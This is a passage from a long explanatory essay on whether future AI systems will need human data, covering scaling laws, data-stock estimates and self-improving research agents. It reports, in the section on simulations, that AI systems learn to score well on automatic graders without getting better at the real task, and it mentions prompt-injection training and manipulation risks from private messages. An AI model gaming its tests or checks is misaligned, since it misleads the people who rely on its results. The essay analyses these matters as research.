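Davidson also expects what he calls a paradigm tax, the extra work of learning techniques that no human has written about. Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invented something equally important, it could write a paper about it, but a model with poor sample efficiency would learn little from one paper. The system would have to write a huge and varied set of examples, or first find a way to learn from fewer. Until then, AI systems might match people at using today's techniques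 but be worse than people at using techniques the systems had invented.

More human data wouldn't solve this problem, because people wouldn't know the new technique either. An AI system could be severely short of data at this stage, and there would still be little reason to collect it from people.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that AI research might not accelerate much until AI systems learn roughly as efficiently as people, because research keeps moving into new areas where researchers have to develop taste from little experience. In a footnote to the essay, Davidson suggests that people would continue to do the parts of research for which data is scarce. Without them, AI systems would have to compensate with constant testing and much more thinking. If people remain involved, the demand for data about how they do research could last well into the second phase.

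### How much the shortages would slow progress

Davidson thinks these slowdowns would be fairly minor, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the software intelligence explosion. He offers no measurement for this estimate, only indirect evidence. Data in many fields has already come close to the human-quality ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which he considers plausible, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

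He also gives an example of how a shortage could slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose that without a shortage, going from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and going from there to superintelligence would take one. If the shortage makes each step 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

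The result depends on the delay shrinking along with everything else. Suppose instead that each step required a new round of real-world data, which always took two months to gather. The table compares the two kinds of delay and adds a third step, again four times as fast as the one before.

| Step | No shortage | Each step 50% longer | Each step 2 months longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
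| Second | 1 month | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Third | 0.25 months | 0.375 months | 2.25 months |

With a fixed delay, no step can take less than two months, however clever the AI becomes. Relatedly, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper on Forethought's website, shows that growth can't head towards infinite speed unless the time for one round of improvement rapidly approaches zero.

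Davidson can accept this result because he thinks the explosion can run on data that AI companies already have or can make. These companies do AI research themselves, so they can watch their systems fail at it and correct the problem straight away. But if every round of improvement had to wait for data from factories, hospitals or customers, the last column of the table would be the better guide.

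### Recording a thousand people at work

Davidson expects AI companies to need a lot of human data once the intelligence explosion is over. By then an AI system might be superb at AI research but know little about how a hospital pharmacy or a shipping office works. He suggests that 1,000 people in each job could wear head-mounted cameras and record their screens. Within four months, he says, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job.

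Recording a thousand people in the same job for four months would capture 4,000 months of work, or about 333 years. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, that comes to 600,000 hours of recordings per job. Covering 1,000 different jobs this way would require a million people.

Whether these recordings are enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. If a person needs two years to learn a job, the recordings contain more than 160 times as much experience as one trainee gets. That would be enough for a learner about as efficient as a person, or even for one that needed a hundred times as much experience. But a learner that needed 50,000 times as much, the low end of the range implied by Patel's figures, would need 100,000 years of experience. 300,000 people would have to record the same job for four months to supply that. This estimate is rough, because Patel's figures compare whole educations,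 and a system that already knew a lot might learn a new job from less experience. Still, it shows why Davidson needs the better learning algorithm to come first.

Recording more people also can't make up for recording them over too short a period. A recording of a tax accountant from September to December may miss the busiest weeks of the year. A recruiter may not find out for a year whether a new employee was a good choice. Davidson allows for some slower cases, such as skills specific to one role, which an AI would have to learn by shadowing the only person who has them.

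### Why companies might refuse to share

Davidson is more uncertain about whether companies would allow the recordings at all. A company's private data may be its main advantage over competitors, and if it gives that data to an AI company, the resulting system may work for those competitors too. Most companies refuse to share their data today, and AI companies win their business by promising not to train on it.

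Davidson expects many to change their minds. An AI company could offer a data owner more than the owner ever expected to earn from the data, perhaps in the AI company's own shares. It could also train a separate system for each customer and promise never to use it elsewhere, though learning would then be slower because the company couldn't combine data from different customers. Davidson thinks that once one firm in a competitive industry had adopted AI, its rivals would struggle to avoid doing the same. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the explosion.

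Even a deal that could benefit everyone might fail, as Forethought illustrates with an imaginary sandwich industry. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third company would have the only ingredient that was still scarce and could take $4 of the $5.

The two sellers would then share $1, down from $2, so no pair wants to sell without the third. If all three sold, at least one of them would earn $3 or less, and it could get $4 by holding out. So all three might keep their data and go on earning $1 each. They could agree to sell together and split the $9 equally, but Davidson notes that they might not manage to coordinate. He isn't sure how realistic the example is.

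Employees might also resist being recorded to train their replacements, and customers might not trust an AI company to keep its promises. Davidson is less worried about privacy law because companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers under standard contracts. He thinks the law could still cause real delays in heavily regulated industries.

### Why today's models need so many experts

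The argument that demand for human data will last starts with how companies train models now. Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts at a task more likely, so it can't work if the model never succeeds. Patel writes in the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers therefore need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories", or step-by-step examples, in every field they want a model to master.

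Patel describes job advertisements for very specific work, such as turning old documents into polished Word files or, for lawyers, writing realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. A model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

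In an earlier essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) compares this work to the expert systems of previous decades, for which developers paid experts to turn their thinking directly into programs. On this view, the need for so many hand-made examples suggests that AI still lacks the core of human learning.

Teaching models skills with huge amounts of human data is inefficient, but it can still be profitable. Patel points out that a developer can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of uses, which no employer can do when training a person. Companies could therefore keep buying that much data for years.

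However, Patel's argument is about today's AI systems. He thinks people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way, and he describes the AI companies' plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a comparable method. He leaves open whether this will work. If it does, his argument gives no reason to think the new learner would need hundreds of experts per skill.

### When there is no data to learn from

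Reed makes a stronger claim. He argues that the data needed to learn most tasks doesn't exist, and that even an excellent learner can't learn from nothing. He admits to arguing boldly and often flippantly, but he draws a serious distinction between writing about tasks, which is plentiful on the internet, and records of people doing them, which are much rarer there.

Computer code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For negotiation or management, the internet mostly has advice and commentary. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He also says Anthropic's Claude models write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but aren't very good at it, because they learned to produce advice that looks good.

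Reed imagines trying to build today's coding models if the internet had never existed. He guesses it would take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other tasks are in that position now. Davidson's plan would collect 600,000 hours for each job, at least 10,000 times less. The two figures are for different learners, since Reed assumes today's level of talent and computing power while Davidson assumes an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. But the gap shows how much Davidson's plan depends on that algorithm.

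Reed doesn't think simulations can supply the missing data. An AI system that practises in a simulation may learn to get high scores without getting better at the real task. He cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI system that improved itself in isolation might do very well on tests but disappoint its users.

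Some information also doesn't exist until people act. An AI system planning a restaurant can't look up whether local people will come back, because they haven't eaten there yet. Reed, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that this is why no amount of intelligence can fully simulate a market. AI systems would have to enter the economy and see how people respond.

This shows that an AI system needs some real-world data, but not that it needs a lot. A person opening their first restaurant doesn't know whether customers will return either, but may learn enough from a few months of trade. A system that learned as well as a person might need to open only one restaurant, while today's systems might need to open thousands. Sample efficiency therefore matters whenever a system has any data to learn from.

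Reed replies that researchers may not be able to find such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Davidson thinks digital tasks are varied enough for most of this testing, with a few real tasks as a check. Neither has direct evidence, because nobody has yet built such a learner.

### How long it takes to record what people know

Reed also told Transformer that a shortage of data would slow AI research itself. Running a research programme takes many skills, from designing experiments to operating huge computer clusters and making their chips. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but haven't written it down and may struggle to explain it.

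Reed's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He imagines every employee wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering questions whenever the AI has a problem. Reed suspects that developers would need months of recordings before they could start, and that the first attempt would fail. They would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data and try again. He thinks such difficulties could add several years to the process.

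The example is a stronger objection to Davidson's third phase than to his second. A software intelligence explosion, by definition, doesn't need better chips, so AI systems could improve a great deal before they had to understand a chip factory. But Reed's point about repeated attempts applies to any job. Davidson's four months cover making the recordings, but not discovering that the cameras missed something important.

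Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to hijack the model reading it. To build the exercises, the company needs people who are exceptionally good at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that only a limited number of them are available to hire.

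He also said that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for today's training methods, and that anyone who tries to scale up too quickly will "just produce slop". His company sells a carefully made alternative, so he has an interest in this view. He accepts that this may change. Davidson claims only that a much better learner could use messy recordings, so they could both be right about the systems they describe.

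Transformer reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared the development of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero. AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of training, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades, because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning. For example, developers can't let a car learn by crashing. Patel adds that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

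The cars are good evidence that learning in the real world can be slow, even with plenty of money, but weaker evidence of a lasting need for human data. A car learns largely from its own driving, which is machine-made data, although that data also records how people drive and cross the road. A better learner might have needed fewer rounds, as the teenager does, but developers would still have had to show that it was safe before releasing it on public roads.

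### How the demand for human data would change

If Davidson is right, the demand for human data should rise until AI systems can do AI research, then fall as they surpass human experts and learn from less data. It should rise again during broad deployment, when AI companies want recordings of thousands of jobs, and fall once their systems have learned those jobs. An AI system that sought data only because it was useful would show roughly the same pattern of demand.

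If Reed is right, AI companies would need a steady supply of data from real work, with no long break in the middle. He thinks organisations that hold such data have far more power than they realise. AI companies might also enter one industry after another to get the data themselves. Reed suggests an AI company could even build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors.

Better learning doesn't guarantee that the total amount of human data needed will fall. Suppose a company teaches its AI 100 skills, each of which takes 10,000 hours of expert work, for a total of a million hours. If a better algorithm cuts this to 100 hours per skill, the company might teach 10,000 skills and again need a million hours. The total falls only if the data needed per skill shrinks faster than the number of skills worth teaching grows. Davidson's second phase is a special case because AI companies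 would concentrate on a single field, AI research.

Several observations would help to separate the two positions.

| What to observe | If better learners need little human data | If human data stays necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Expert examples needed for a skill absent from earlier training | Fall steeply from one generation of models to the next | Stay high, or fall only for tasks like coding |
| An algorithm developed on digital tasks, then tried on physical ones | Learns from about as much practice as a person needs | Needs large new collections of data in each field |
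| Progress made in simulations | Carries over to real work after a few checks | Often disappears when real customers or colleagues judge the work |
| Demand for experts once AI systems do most AI research | Falls, then jumps as companies automate other jobs | Stays high or keeps rising |
| Data bought for a job after an AI has learned it | Little, apart from occasional updates | A continuing supply |

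The growing market for expert data isn't on the list because both positions predict it. Davidson expects shortages in the first phase, and the market would also grow if human data were permanently necessary.

Evidence about how much AI research is automated may not settle the question either. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that people who disagree about the pace of progress start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same figures differently. A commenter on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed studying the obstacles to automating real tasks, including data efficiency, generalisation and the supply of human examples. The first row of the table describes one such study, which researchers could start now by choosing a skill that almost nobody has written about and counting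 how many examples each new model needs to learn it.

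## What more data buys

Davidson and Reed disagree about how much human data future systems will need, but neither disputes that today's models improve with more of it (claim 2). The best evidence for this claim comes from scaling laws. To fit a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then measure how well each predicts text it hasn't seen.

### How prediction error falls

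A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its error, or loss, is high when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. The loss would be about 1.95 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one in seven, and 0 if it gave every correct token a probability of 1.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Where data was the main limit, using ten times as much cut the loss by about 20%. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss, so Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train larger models. By their formula, ten times the computing power called for less than twice the data.

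Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) overturned this advice. They trained over 400 models on up to 500 billion tokens and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the computing power requires about three times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the earlier result relied on early stages of training, which biased it towards larger models trained for less time.

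To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that this took the same computing power as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on only about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better, and many developers adopted its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb.

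The formula behind this work, often called the Chinchilla scaling law, is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss on unseen text.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
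- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data, with B and b playing the same roles.

Hoffmann and colleagues published B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. With 1 trillion tokens, the data term is 410.7 / (10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.18. With 10 trillion tokens, it is about 0.09.

These values turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted them badly, partly because the original paper had rounded b down from 0.2849 and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that B is about 2,085 and b about 0.366.

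| Training tokens | Data term, published fit | Data term, 2024 replication |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| 10 trillion | 0.094 | 0.037 |
| 100 trillion | 0.049 | 0.016 |

Extra data looks less valuable in the replication, where going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.048, compared with 0.085 under the published fit. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest dataset in the original experiments had 500 billion tokens, and the new estimate of B is very uncertain. But the corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published fit implies about 70.

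Under either fit, each equal reduction in loss needs a larger multiple of data than the last. With the corrected values, a developer who starts with 1 trillion tokens and wants to lower the loss by 0.02 four times would need a total of about 2 trillion tokens, then 6 trillion, 28 trillion and 2,300 trillion. A fifth reduction would be impossible because the data term would already be below 0.02. A likely reason is that common patterns, such as grammar, appear on almost every page, so a model learns them early, while rarer facts might appear once in a billion pages.

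### What a lower loss is worth

If the loss falls by 0.048, the model gives the correct next token about 5% more probability, as a geometric average. How much this helps users depends on which tokens improve. Getting better at predicting cookie notices lowers the loss but doesn't make the model more useful. If the model learns to get the final number right in worked maths problems, users may notice a big difference, even though only one token in several hundred has changed.

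In practice, loss and ability usually improve together. Kaplan and colleagues found that as loss fell on the kind of text they trained on, loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) chose their training methods by loss alone and only then tested the models on three sets of fairly simple questions, where models with lower loss made fewer mistakes.

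Such tests can't show how much a small drop in loss adds to harder skills, such as running a research project. Muennighoff and colleagues warn in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that loss can be an imperfect guide to performance on language tasks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointing in 2025, which added to doubts about training ever larger models. GPT-4.5's reception doesn't isolate the effect of data, because larger training runs usually combine more data with larger models and more computing power.

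The relationship is uncertain for the most capable systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider two possibilities in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. New capabilities might grow in proportion to computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, or each equal gain in capability might require multiplying that adjusted computing power again. They think nobody can give a definitive answer. Claim 2 is therefore well supported if "more capable" means better at predicting text, but the size of the benefit is much less certain if it means better at difficult work.

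### How much human text there is

A system that kept moving down this curve would eventually run out of public text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with data up to 2024) estimated when this would happen. It multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, by the average amount of text per page to get about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

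Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They also accounted for developers training on the same text several times. With both adjustments, *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the update, estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

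The largest training datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate they would reach 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues used a more careful model that also accounts for limits on computing power, and they too got a median date of 2028. Their range was 2026 to 2032, or about a year earlier if developers trained models on more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, which improves smaller models that are cheaper to run.

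Epoch AI's 80% confidence interval runs from 2026 to 2032, and it is now 2026. Some of the largest developers don't publish the size of their datasets, so it is hard to check how close developers are to using up the stock. Patel estimates that the most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which would put some of them within the range for the whole effective stock.

Hiring people to write more wouldn't help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

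Private text is a much larger source. They estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), which would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion. They think using this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They expect it to be lower quality than ordinary web pages, and consider training on it a grave violation of users' privacy.

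The scaling law gives another reason to doubt that private messages would be worth collecting in bulk. Increasing the data from 510 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.012 under the published fit and 0.004 under the corrected one. These figures are rough because they extrapolate the formula thousands of times beyond the original experiments, and they treat a private message as equivalent to a web page. They also don't measure what messages reveal about the people who wrote them. A system trying to influence one person could learn a lot from that person's messages, even if a million people's messages would barely improve its general abilities.

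### Training on the same text again

A developer can reuse the text it has instead of finding more. Each pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four epochs were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but that the benefit of repetition fell quickly after that. Under their formula, no number of repeats can make a dataset worth more than a fixed multiple of its original size, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains. Villalobos and colleagues put this multiple at 3 to 15 but used at most 5, because reaching the higher figures would make training very inefficient.

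Too much repetition can also make a model worse. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how a model that keeps seeing the same text begins to memorise it instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere, so its loss on new text rises. This is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs that overfit when they fitted their formula, so the formula doesn't predict this effect.

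Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get if data were fixed but computing power were unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, the best loss they could reach was 3.75, because adding either epochs or parameters eventually caused overfitting. They then made two changes:

- They used up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. Larger models now did better, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large one.
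- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method known as ensembling. With infinitely many infinitely large models, the estimated loss was 3.17.

Standard methods would need 5.17 times as much data to match the last figure. That comparison extrapolates to infinity twice, but the best ensemble Kim and colleagues actually trained, which had five models, still did as well as standard methods would with 3.75 times the data. A company also wouldn't have to run all those models for its users. When Kim and colleagues trained a single small model partly on text written by an ensemble of eight, the small model kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

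They also tried a more practical case, taking a model with 3 billion parameters that had finished its general training and training it further on mathematical text. The table shows its average score on three maths tests.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 4 billion tokens, standard method | 31% |
| 73 billion tokens, standard method | 39% |
| 4 billion tokens, repeated, with an ensemble of eight | 41% |

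The standard method improved a lot with more data, which supports claim 2. But with better training, 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens were enough to reach that score. The comparison doesn't show how well the better method would have done with all 73 billion.

In 2026 several papers tried to make such training more predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets, and strong weight decay cut it by about 70%. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, a new recipe for training on 100 million tokens beat an earlier one by a margin that grew with computing power.

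*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also finds a practical limit: reaching the best possible result can take an enormous number of training steps, which must run one after another. A company with a deadline therefore couldn't meet it just by buying more chips. According to the paper, its results also may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

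These experiments use about as much language as a person takes in while growing up. At 0.8 words per token, 200 million tokens is 160 million words, close to Patel's estimate of 200 million by adulthood. The resulting models are far less capable than an adult. Closing the gap of at least 50,000 times between people and the most advanced models would take six or seven improvements as large as Kim and colleagues', and each would have to keep its full effect when combined with the others.

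### Whether a better learner wants more data or less

None of these papers works out how much data a much better learner should be trained on. The calculation below does, by adding one assumption to the Chinchilla formula. Suppose a new learner extracts *k* times as much from each token. It then behaves as if it had *k* times as many tokens, so its data term becomes B/(kD)ᵇ.

The gain from one more token is roughly:

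bB / (kᵇ D¹⁺ᵇ)

For an ordinary learner, *k* is 1, so the better learner's gain from the next token is k⁻ᵇ times the ordinary learner's. If *k* is 10 and b is 0.28, that is about half as much. The better learner learns ten times as much from each new token, but it has already learned so much from the earlier ones that there is less left to gain.

How much less data a more data-efficient learner would buy depends on its goal. If *k* = 10 and it only has to match the ordinary learner, it needs a tenth of the data. But if it keeps buying as long as the improvement is worth more than the price, and each equal reduction in loss has the same value, the amount it buys is proportional to *k* to the power −b/(1+b). For *k* = 10, that is about 60% of what the ordinary learner buys.

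The table gives results for three values of *k*, the last of which is the low end of the gap Patel describes. In each cell, the first figure uses the published b of 0.28 and the second uses the corrected 0.366.

| How much more the learner extracts (*k*) | Value of the next token | Amount of data it buys | Rise in the value of each gain that would keep purchases level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 52% or 43% | 60% or 54% | 1.9 or 2.3 times |
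| 100 times | 28% or 19% | 37% or 29% | 3.6 or 5.4 times |
| 50,000 times | 5% or 2% | 9% or 6% | 21 or 52 times |

So even a learner that was 50,000 times better would still buy 6% to 9% as much data, if it had reason to keep improving. Better learning reduces the demand for data, but by much less than one might expect, so claims 1 and 4 could both be true despite the tension between them.

Some evidence supports writing the better learner's data as *k*D. When Kim and colleagues compared their methods on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, the loss fell at almost the same rate for each, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. This suggests that the better methods multiply the value of data by a constant at every scale, although Kim and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. A completely new learning algorithm might change the exponent b itself. With a larger b, the loss would fall faster at first,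 but more data of the same kind would soon add little.

### When small gains become more valuable

The calculation assumes that every improvement is worth the same. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue calls for a data-collection effort on the scale of Stargate, the giant project to build data centres for AI. But he argues that "as models get more capable, the value of the marginal dataset goes up". Automating a whole job means covering all its tasks, tools and unusual cases, so a dataset that adds 1% matters much more if it takes a system from 99% of the job to 100%.

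Suppose a job has 20 steps and a system has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the job 36% of the time. Raising its success rate on each step to 96% brings the completion rate to 44%, a gain of 8 percentage points. Going from 99% to 100% on each step raises the completion rate from 82% to 100%, a gain of 18 points, so the same improvement per step adds more than twice as much when the system is already better.

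The last column of the table shows how much more valuable each reduction in loss would have to become for this effect to raise demand. For a learner that extracts ten times as much from each token, demand would rise if each reduction became more than about twice as valuable, which seems possible for a system about to take over a whole job. For a learner 50,000 times better, each reduction would have to be worth 21 to 52 times as much, which is a much stronger claim. DePue doesn't try to measure the effect. Once a system can do the entire job, more data about that job is worth almost nothing, so total demand would keep growing only if there were always more jobs to learn.

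His argument is also mainly about specific kinds of missing data. A system that fails on one unusual type of insurance claim needs examples of that type, and another trillion tokens of ordinary web text might contain none.

### Which human data still helps

The scaling law gives every token equal weight, but developers value some tokens more than others. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model performed best when trained on only the highest-quality 10% of a web dataset. Adding the other 90% appeared to be no better than repeating that 10%. More human data may therefore not improve a model if the data is ordinary web text.

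Better datasets may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress, as Davidson allows. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that few changes to algorithms have had a massive effect in recent years. The main one he names is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which depends on good sets of tasks.

Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests a similar idea by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Using a new recipe with an old dataset, and an old recipe with a new dataset, helps separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the data. The essay credits data with most of the improvement. The test was fairly small and covered only the first stage of training, so it doesn't settle what drives progress in the largest models.

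Data can also help by covering something new, which Davidson calls coverage. Suppose, as a simplification, that each field had its own loss and followed its own copy of the scaling law. In a field with only 1 billion tokens, another 9 billion would lower the loss by about 0.6 under either fit. In a field that already had 1 trillion, adding 9 trillion, a thousand times as much new data, would lower it by less than 0.1. Real fields overlap, and a model can apply some of what it learns in one to another, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, this difference is why an AI developer might pay a lot for a small archive of pharmacy records and ignore a huge collection of restaurant reviews.

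The history of code and mathematics fits this pattern. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* attributes most of the gains in mathematics to gathering high-quality datasets, including university exercises, rather than to making models larger. The developer Qwen reported collecting up to 1 trillion tokens of maths data, some of it synthetic. DePue credits OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused collection of text, tasks and training environments.

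He thinks two kinds of data would help the most advanced models most. One is harder material in fields they already know, such as maths problems, code and legal drafts. The other is knowledge that isn't on the public internet, such as undocumented procedures, private company data and skills that people have never written down. He expects that with equally good data, models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering.

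This is a plausible reading of where models do well and badly, but it isn't a controlled test. Answers to software tasks are also easier to check automatically than legal advice, so equal amounts of data might not produce equal skill. A company could test this reading by training two copies of the same model, giving only one a large set of accountants' work, and comparing how well they handle real accounts.

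Genewein and colleagues are less worried about supply. They think developers may overcome a shortage of high-quality data fairly smoothly by training on data that AI systems generate through interaction, in simulations and in the real world. If they are right, a system could keep needing more data without needing much more from people. It would still need people for facts that only they can supply, such as how a particular office handles a disputed invoice or what a patient didn't tell the doctor.

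## Whether AI systems can improve how they learn

Davidson expects AI systems to need less human data because he expects them to find better ways of learning. Claim 1 is that they can find such ways. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by having AI systems improve an answer, the code around a model, a model's weights, or the rule a learner uses to change its weights. A better learning rule is the most direct evidence for the claim, because better answers or code can raise a system's scores without changing how it learns.

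### How learning to learn works

Most methods for learning to learn have two loops. In the inner loop, a learner practises one task. The outer loop scores how well the learner does after practising, adjusts it, and tries it on more tasks. It therefore rewards the learner for picking up a new task well from the data available. In symbols, where θ stands for the adjustable parts of the learner, the outer loop tries to minimise:

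average over tasks *T* of: error on *T* after learning from *T*'s data with settings θ

For example, suppose a learner has to estimate how late a bus route runs on average. Across a city's routes, the average delay is 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes between routes. On any one day, a route's delay differs from its own average with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The learner starts with a guess *s*, sees one day's delay *x*, and moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

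new guess = *s* + α(*x* − *s*)

A learner with α = 1 uses the delay it saw as its new guess, and its average squared error is 16. The outer loop shows the learner one day from each route in an archive, compares the new guess with the route's long-run average, and adjusts *s* and α to reduce the error. It ends up with *s* = 10 and α = 0.2, which gives an average squared error of 3.2. A learner that averages the delays it has seen needs five days to do as well, so the tuned learner is five times as sample-efficient on these buses.

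The outer loop needs data too. If the archive covers 200 routes for 10 days each, the outer loop has used 2,000 observations. The tuned learner needs four fewer observations per new route, so it has to learn 500 new routes to save as many observations as the outer loop used.

The saving also depends on the new routes being like the old ones. In a city where buses average 30 minutes late, the tuned learner's squared error after one day is about 259, compared with 16 for the learner that uses that day's delay as its estimate. The tuned learner does worse because much of what the outer loop found applies only to the city it was tuned on. Experiments on learning to learn therefore have to test the learner on tasks unlike those it trained on.

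Real systems have far more adjustable parts. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, lists earlier work on learned starting weights, training settings and update rules. *Introducing neuromodulation in deep neural networks to learn adaptive behaviours* describes a common setup for agents that learn from rewards. Each episode puts the agent in a new environment drawn from a large family, and the outer loop scores the agent on its total reward over all episodes, so an agent does well if it quickly works out which environment it is in.

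### Better answers and better agents

Revising an answer does not make a model better at the next task. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation that covered nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original meaning less, and less consistently. The revisions also drifted towards the revising model's usual way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors.

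An agent can keep what it learns by storing it outside the model's weights. *Recursa* (2026), by Zhu, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba, describes a system that writes down instructions, reusable skills and notes on its past attempts. The system first reads the documents of a new field and sets itself practice tasks about them. It then attempts training tasks, works out why it failed, and edits its notes. It keeps an edit only if the edit fixes failures without causing new ones on tasks it could already do.

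On a benchmark about a law firm's knowledge, Recursa raised the share of unseen tasks it fully passed from 30% to 55% with one language model and from 35% to 46% with another. People supplied the documents, training tasks and feedback, and the model and its surrounding software stayed the same. The system therefore improved largely by studying human data, which supports claim 2 as much as claim 1. It also kept notes on how its attempts at learning had gone, to guide later ones, but the pass rates don't show how much the notes helped.

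The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, lets a coding agent edit its own program. According to Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, the system picks an agent from an archive, diagnoses its weaknesses, and has it modify its own code. It then tests the new version and decides whether to add it to the archive. Any archived agent can become the parent of several others, so the versions form a family tree.

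The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't change the language model's weights. It also assumes, as Srikanth and colleagues point out, that an agent that scores higher on software tasks will be better at improving its own code. A later system, Hyperagents, also allows changes to the agent that proposes the improvements. Both systems select for higher task scores, so a rising score could come from better tools or planning without any gain in sample efficiency.

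Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI tested agents on AI research. Their system, AIDE², has an inner loop in which a research agent tries to improve programs, such as code for training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent scores better on data it couldn't see while working. Every version has the same dollar budget for each task, so it can't improve its score by spending more.

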